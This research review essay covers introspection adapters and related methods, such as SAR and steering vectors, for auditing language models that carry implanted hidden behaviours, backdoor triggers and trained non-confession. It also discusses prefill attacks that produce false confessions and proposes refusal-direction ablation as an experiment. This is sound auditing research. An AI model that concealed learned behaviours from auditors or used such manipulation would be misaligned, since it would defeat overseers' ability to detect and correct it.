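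Kutsyk and Zieliński measured false reports in an independent test of the adapter that Shenoy and colleagues released for Qwen3-14B. They used seven models with hidden behaviours and one control with none. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. This measure is also lenient, because if each answer independently has a 10 percent chance of being right, the hit rate is 41 percent.

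The adapter's average hit rate was 39 percent, but it varied from 0 to 100 percent between models. It always succeeded with a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, and never with one that switches entirely to French. For the two models with almost no correct reports, at least 99 percent of answers confidently described some other behaviour, as did 59 percent of answers across all eight models.

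The only real effect of fine-tuning on the control model was a tendency towards thorough answers. Without an adapter, the model reported this tendency for 55 percent of questions. With the adapter, this fell to 36 percent, mostly because the model reported invented quirks instead. The adapter therefore made self-reports less accurate for a model with no hidden behaviour to report.

Two details suggest that the adapter's successes depend on similarity to its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to reconstruct how Shenoy and colleagues had divided their models between training and testing. Under the default settings, both behaviours with perfect scores would have been in the training set, though Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm that Shenoy and colleagues used those settings. They also retrained the French-inserting model. With a recipe like the original, the hit rate was again 100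 percent, so the adapter had not merely memorised one set of weights. With a higher-capacity recipe for the same behaviour, it fell to 10 percent. An auditor may not know which recipe someone else used to train a model.

This test has limits. Shenoy and colleagues found that model size matters a great deal, so their adapter for Llama 70B may do better than the one for Qwen3-14B. Kutsyk and Zieliński were also comparing the adapter with a competing method of their own.

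### Training an adapter for each model

Kutsyk and Zieliński's method, SAR, trains a new adapter for every model under audit, using that model's fine-tuning data. It takes the average difference between the model's activations on this data and on ordinary prompts as the direction of the learned behaviour. It then trains the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another part of the training stops the model from performing the behaviour (for example, answering in French) when it should be describing it in English.

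SAR's average hit rate was 66 percent, and 29 percent of its answers were made up. When independent raters checked the labels, its advantage in avoiding made-up answers shrank from a factor of two to a factor of between 1.3 and 1.7.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the introspection adapter, because SAR needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor who has it could also read. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore checked whether the reports depend on what the model learned or only on what the data contains. They trained SAR at five points during the fine-tuning of the model that switches to French. The data was the same throughout, but the hit rate rose from at most 8 percent before the model had properly learned the behaviour to above 50 percent afterwards.

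SAR also sometimes described behaviour that went beyond the training data. One model was trained only to answer trivia questions wrongly, but became more generally untruthful under certain system prompts. SAR's reports often described this general tendency, while the introspection adapter's never did. Raters accepted only about 30 percent of the reports that the judge model had classed as general, so SAR does have an advantage, but a smaller one than the judge's classifications suggested.

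With both methods, models often make up the trigger even when they describe the behaviour correctly. For example, a model that switches to French after a secret code might report that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish.

### Making false reports less harmful

If the adapter produces a report for nearly every model, the existence of a report is not evidence of a problem. The report's content matters instead, and an auditor can check its accuracy in several ways.

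One way to identify invented claims is to run the adapter on the original model as well and see which claims become more common after fine-tuning. Claims that appear equally often in both models are probably inventions. Shenoy and colleagues made a similar comparison for sandbagging, but used other models with hidden behaviours as the baseline.

An auditor can also ask about one behaviour at a time. In a side experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added yes/no questions to the training, including some about whether the model has a particular behaviour. The resulting adapter answered more than 90 percent of those questions correctly. The auditor could use general questions to collect candidate behaviours, then check each one, ideally by also giving the model prompts that should bring the behaviour out.

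The reports are also easy to manipulate. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a small set of experiments with the released Llama 70B adapter, prefilled the start of the model's answers with misleading words and got wrong confessions almost every time. The original model also made a false claim after a neutral opening, with or without the adapter, so the adapter is not the sole cause. But prefilling is a common way to get information that a model otherwise withholds, and an auditor who combines it with the adapter may get a confession that only repeats their own suggestion.

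In the same experiments, a steering vector for the role of a spy, taken from unrelated research on personas, matched the adapter's detection rate without the adapter. The tests were small, but they suggest the adapter may work partly by putting the model into a more talkative or revealing role. Partly because much smaller adapters also work, Shenoy and colleagues similarly suspect that the adapter switches on an "introspection mode" and draws out knowledge the model already has. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense, in which a model uses information about itself that it could not have got from its training data.

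### Other follow-ups in 2026

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied changes that nobody had implanted on purpose. Its prompts name a category of behaviour and ask the model to compare itself with the base model. Naming the category makes the question easier than the ones Shenoy and colleagues asked. However, one prompt asks what changed, "if anything", which lets the model answer that nothing changed and so addresses the main weakness of Shenoy and colleagues' training.

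*LoRAcles* scales up the training data. Its researchers fine-tuned LoRA adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trained a model to answer questions about those documents from the adapters. Because they didn't have to invent and implant behaviours, they could use up to 100,000 adapters, compared with several hundred copies for Shenoy and colleagues. Performance rose smoothly with the amount of data. The method beat the previous best result on AuditBench and was the first to have some success naming triggers that depend on meaning, such as a subject that the prompt mentions. Goel and colleagues' failure with secret codes therefore seems less likely to reflect a general limit, though a random code may still be harder to recover than a subject.

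### Refusals and temporary attachment

An introspection adapter has a safety advantage over a permanent edit because users never interact with the altered model. The auditor questions M + Δ + A, while users query M + Δ. Detaching A restores the audited weights exactly, so the deployed model's refusal rate stays the same even if the adapter changes refusals while attached.

The advantage disappears if a developer releases the model with the adapter still attached. Ablating the refusal direction in a private copy protects users equally well, so this is a reason to prefer temporary use to permanent edits, but not to prefer adapters to ablation.

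Even in a private audit, the answers come from the model with the adapter attached. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* suggests that the adapter may suppress the behaviour it gets the model to report. An auditor who wants to confirm a report should therefore detach the adapter before testing the model's behaviour.

Shenoy and colleagues don't report testing refusals with the adapter attached. The refusals of the nine covertly fine-tuned models were already compromised, and the test on those models measured only whether the adapter revealed this. The closest evidence is an informal test in *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, where the Llama model's answers to controversial questions were at least as well aligned with the adapter as without it. This is reassuring about the model's stated values, but the questions didn't test whether it refuses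 harmful requests.

The loss of refusals in *Steering Awareness* is a reason to test whether the introspection adapter also reduces them. The ordinary helpful answers in the *Steering Awareness* adapter's training may have caused that loss, and the introspection adapter avoids this possible cause because it is trained only on self-descriptions. But many of those are statements such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm", and nobody knows how learning to say such things in the first person affects refusals. A suitable test would give the same harmful requests to the original model and to several fine-tuned copies, with and without the adapter.

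Nobody appears to have tried refusal ablation on these models either. AuditBench does not include it, and Shenoy and colleagues did not add it. The closest tool is honesty steering, which adds a vector computed from the difference between honest and dishonest answers. With this tool, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not learned and the agent pursued these false leads. Refusal ablation raised the rate of false reports in Gemma, so it could mislead the agent in the same way.

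A second steering vector did help on some models. Sheshadri and colleagues made it from the difference between openings that draw out confessions and ordinary openings. On models trained on documents and then trained with SFT not to confess, it did better than plain chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours. Steering along a single direction can therefore help reveal what a model learned.

Whether the refusal direction would do so depends on how these models hide their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained them on conversations from which another model had removed the revealing content. A model can learn from such examples to give harmless-sounding answers without refusing, in which case removing the refusal direction might change little. The experiment would be simple to run because the 56 models and the agent are public. A researcher could give the agent an ablated copy of each model and compare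 its success rate and number of false leads with those for the introspection adapter.

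## How few trained parameters are enough

Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapter draws out knowledge the model already has, partly because the adapter can be so small that it has little capacity to teach the model anything new.

### Shrinking the adapter

Shenoy and colleagues varied the adapter's size on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. They trained adapters on six categories of implanted behaviour, from a rank-16 adapter on every layer down to a single bias vector at layer 20, and tested them on a benchmark of eight settings. The parameter counts in the table are calculated from the model's dimensions, assuming that the full adapter covers the usual seven matrices in each layer. The rank-1 adapter's count depends on whether it covers one matrix or all seven.

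| Addition to the model | Numbers trained | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Baseline |
| Bias vector at layer 20 | 5,120 | 2.38 times the baseline |
| Rank-1 adapter at one layer | 22,528 to 100,352 | 68.9% of the full adapter's rate |
| Rank-16 adapter on all layers | About 64 million | Full rate |

The two results are hard to compare because the bias vector's is given relative to no adapter and the rank-1 adapter's relative to the full adapter. In the earlier tests, this model's reports were correct under 10 percent of the time without an adapter and 64.4 percent of the time with one trained on seven categories. If those rates also apply here, the bias vector reached at most 24 percent and the rank-1 adapter about 44 percent. One vector is therefore enough to produce some correct reports, but probably fewer than half as many as the full adapter.

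The adapter also needs few training examples. In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, cutting their number from 100 to 12 lowered the rate of correct reports by only 6 percent.

### Why the layer matters

Shenoy and colleagues found that single-layer adapters worked better in later layers up to the middle of the model, and worse beyond it. Only the layers after an adapter can respond to what it adds. If the adapter switches on an "introspection mode", as Shenoy and colleagues suspect, it has to do so before the layers that find the relevant information and pass it on.

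In very early layers, the problem is instead that the model has not yet computed the higher-level features that an adapter could respond to. This explanation fits a rank-1 adapter but not a bias vector, which ignores its input. Yet the Gemma bias vector also worked best near the middle, at layer 29 of 62.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* gives a clue about where in the model the answer forms. The paper paired fine-tuned models that had become safer with ones that had become riskier. It gave both models in a pair the same question and introspection adapter, started the answer with "I became slightly", and copied activations from one model into the other. Copying the outputs of MLPs in late layers did most to move the answer towards "safer" or "riskier". An adapter placed after those layers would come too late to influence that choice.

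Where in the model the behaviour is learned also matters. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products for invented characters according to hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price, but never to state those weights. When they trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, it learned to choose well but could not report the weights accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate.

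Qwen3-32B made choices that closely matched the intended weights long before it could report its preferences accurately. Between two points in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while the correlation between its choices and its reports rose from 0.25 to 0.83. Over the same period, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting preferences into words can only use information stored in the layers before them.

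### Traces of the behaviour without an adapter

If the knowledge is already in the model, it might be detectable without an adapter. Shenoy and colleagues looked for it with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to estimate what the model would output if it stopped there.

They examined one quirk, in which the model adds a caution label to each sentence, listing hazards and protective gear. They drew up a list of about 1,650 related tokens and measured how prominently these appeared among the top K tokens at each layer and position. Their measure, NDCG, gives more credit to related tokens near the top:

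NDCG = (sum of 1 / log₂(i + 1) over the ranks i that hold related tokens) ÷ (the same sum over all K ranks)

With K = 3 and related tokens in first and third place, the score is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5), or about 0.70.

Even without an adapter, tokens related to the quirk appeared in the middle layers while the model read the question and while it wrote its answer. They faded before the final layers, and the model did not mention the quirk. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix in layer 20 made these tokens stronger, spread them over more positions and kept some prominent up to the last layer. The late fading without an adapter resembles what Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw with injected concepts.

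This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single behaviour, and that behaviour makes it harder to interpret. Chat models' self-descriptions often mention safety, so words about caution might appear even in a model that never learned the quirk. One position where the signal appeared was the word "ensuring", which would fit an ordinary promise to be safe. Running the same analysis on the original Qwen3-14B would show how much of the signal comes from the quirk.

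### When the vector is the fine-tuning

A single vector can install a behaviour as well as prompt a model to report one. Shenoy and colleagues add their vector to a model that has already learned a behaviour, so that it reports that behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model by training only a vector, then asked the model about its new behaviour without adding anything else.

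Gemma 3 12B was trained to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option, with neither option labelled. Training a single vector was enough for the model to make the right choices and say whether it was risky or safe. It did so at least as well as models trained with LoRA adapters.

The adapters worked in much the same way as the vector. Wang and colleagues compared what a single-layer adapter added at 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that the additions lay almost exactly along one line. For the model trained to be safe, this direction was associated under the logit lens with words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents such concepts and uses them for many purposes, so strengthening one changes both the model's choices and its self-descriptions.

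This worked only for some behaviours. A model trained to take risks only after a trigger behaved almost perfectly on new examples but could not report that it had a trigger. Models trained with LoRA adapters could not report it either.

Even the successful reports may not require self-knowledge. A vector that strengthens the concept of risk could make "risk" a more likely answer to any question that offers it as an option. To help test this, researchers could ask the same model what a cautious stranger would prefer.

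Bozoukov and colleagues extended the result to insecure code and to a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. A model with a rank-1 adapter on one matrix described its behaviour correctly in 85 percent of answers about code, compared with 82 percent for a model with a rank-32 adapter on every layer. The small adapter did somewhat worse in the word game, with 66 and 56 percent for two secret words, compared with 72 and 68 percent for the larger adapter.

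The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly at right angles, and using either one for the other task gave correct answers at most 22 percent of the time. Each vector seems to encode its own behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues' vector has to work with hundreds of behaviours, so it can't encode any particular one. The success of vectors that install behaviours is therefore weak evidence about how small an addition can prompt a report.

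### From a small change to existing knowledge

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) adopts the working assumption that an added vector can amplify features a network already has but can't create new ones. The size argument rests on the same premise. In the paper's mathematics experiments, a trained vector matched full fine-tuning for most combinations of model and test. This result is consistent with the assumption's prediction, but it doesn't rule out that a vector also adds something new.

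The bias vector is the same for every fine-tuned copy, so it can't be what makes their correct answers differ. This is the best argument for existing knowledge, and it applies to the full adapter too.

The vector's small size doesn't rule out memorisation. At 16 bits per number, it holds about 82,000 bits, or 137 for each of the roughly 600 behaviours in six categories. A ten-token description needs only about 33 bits if the model already gives each token a 10 percent probability, though training is unlikely to store descriptions that efficiently. Correct reports of behaviours absent from training are better evidence against memorisation, because the vector can't have stored their descriptions. Goel and colleagues got such reports for 100 new topics, but with a rank-16 adapter rather than a vector.

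Training a small vector can still teach a model a style of answering and a plausible guess. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a related task. An adapter was trained to transform an internal vector h and insert it into a question about the vector's meaning, so that a frozen Llama 3.1 8B would produce the right label. The simplest adapter had only a scale α and a bias vector b, and inserted αh + b. Adding b accounted for about 85 percent of the best adapter's improvement in the loss.

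To see what b had learned, they set h to zero. An adapter trained on Wikipedia topics then answered "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", although it had nothing to describe. In another test, they trained on labels written in capitals. Every answer was in capitals when h was weak, but only 1.4 percent were when h was strong. Capitals barely affected accuracy, so b mainly supplied the format and a default answer, while h supplied the specific content. With real topic vectors, this simple adapter's best answer matched the right topic 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent without training.

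The 2.38-fold gain could be a similar mixture, because Shenoy and colleagues' test leaves some room for guessing:

- Some questions about heuristics describe the task. If the task is choosing a home, "I pick the cheapest" is a reasonable guess.
- The quirk and backdoor categories share many behaviours, so a behaviour held out of one may appear in the other.
- The judge accepts a report that names the right kind of behaviour with the wrong details.

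Guessing can do well in other experiments too. Before any training on preferences, all but the smallest of Atkinson and colleagues' models described their own choices better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions. Random weights remove this shortcut. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts*, a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-14B judged whether new models had become safer, riskier or neither in new categories. It was right 47.0 percent of the time, less than the 48.4 percent it would have scored by always giving the most common answer from training. It did better than this baseline on a measure that weights the three answers equally, so it was not only guessing.

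With a small adapter, a model's explanations may also fail to keep up with changes in its behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain how hints affect their answers and tested whether the explanations fitted a model's current behaviour better than its original behaviour. Adapters of every rank from 32 to 256 changed the behaviour, but the explanations followed the change only when the rank was high enough.

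### Separating knowledge from guesswork

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a second bias vector as a control, using the same copies and questions but shuffling the descriptions among copies in the same category. This vector could learn the style and the typical answers, but not which description belongs to which copy. Researchers would then score the reports from both vectors against the copy's own behaviour and against the behaviours of other copies in the category.

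If a copy's reports match other copies' behaviours as often as its own, the model has learned only a style of reporting and a guess at the behaviour. If the correctly trained vector produces reports specific to each copy and the shuffled one does not, the information was in the model, but training on correct descriptions helped connect it to words. If even the shuffled vector produces specific reports, that would be very strong evidence for elicitation, because its training never indicated which answer was right.

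Kutsyk and Zieliński ran a related control for their adapter, which they train to keep the direction of the learned behaviour active. When they substituted a random direction with matched geometry, the adapter produced no correct reports. Learning the right answer style was therefore not enough to produce correct reports in their method, although their rank-64 adapter has far more trained parameters than a bias vector.

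A model could report its behaviour correctly even if the report and the behaviour came from different sources. Atkinson and colleagues tested for a shared source by measuring which parts of an adapter mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, the similarity between the two averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. Scores for accurate and inaccurate models overlapped, so the measure can't determine whether a particular model's choices and reports share a source. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer without drawing on whatever drives its choices.
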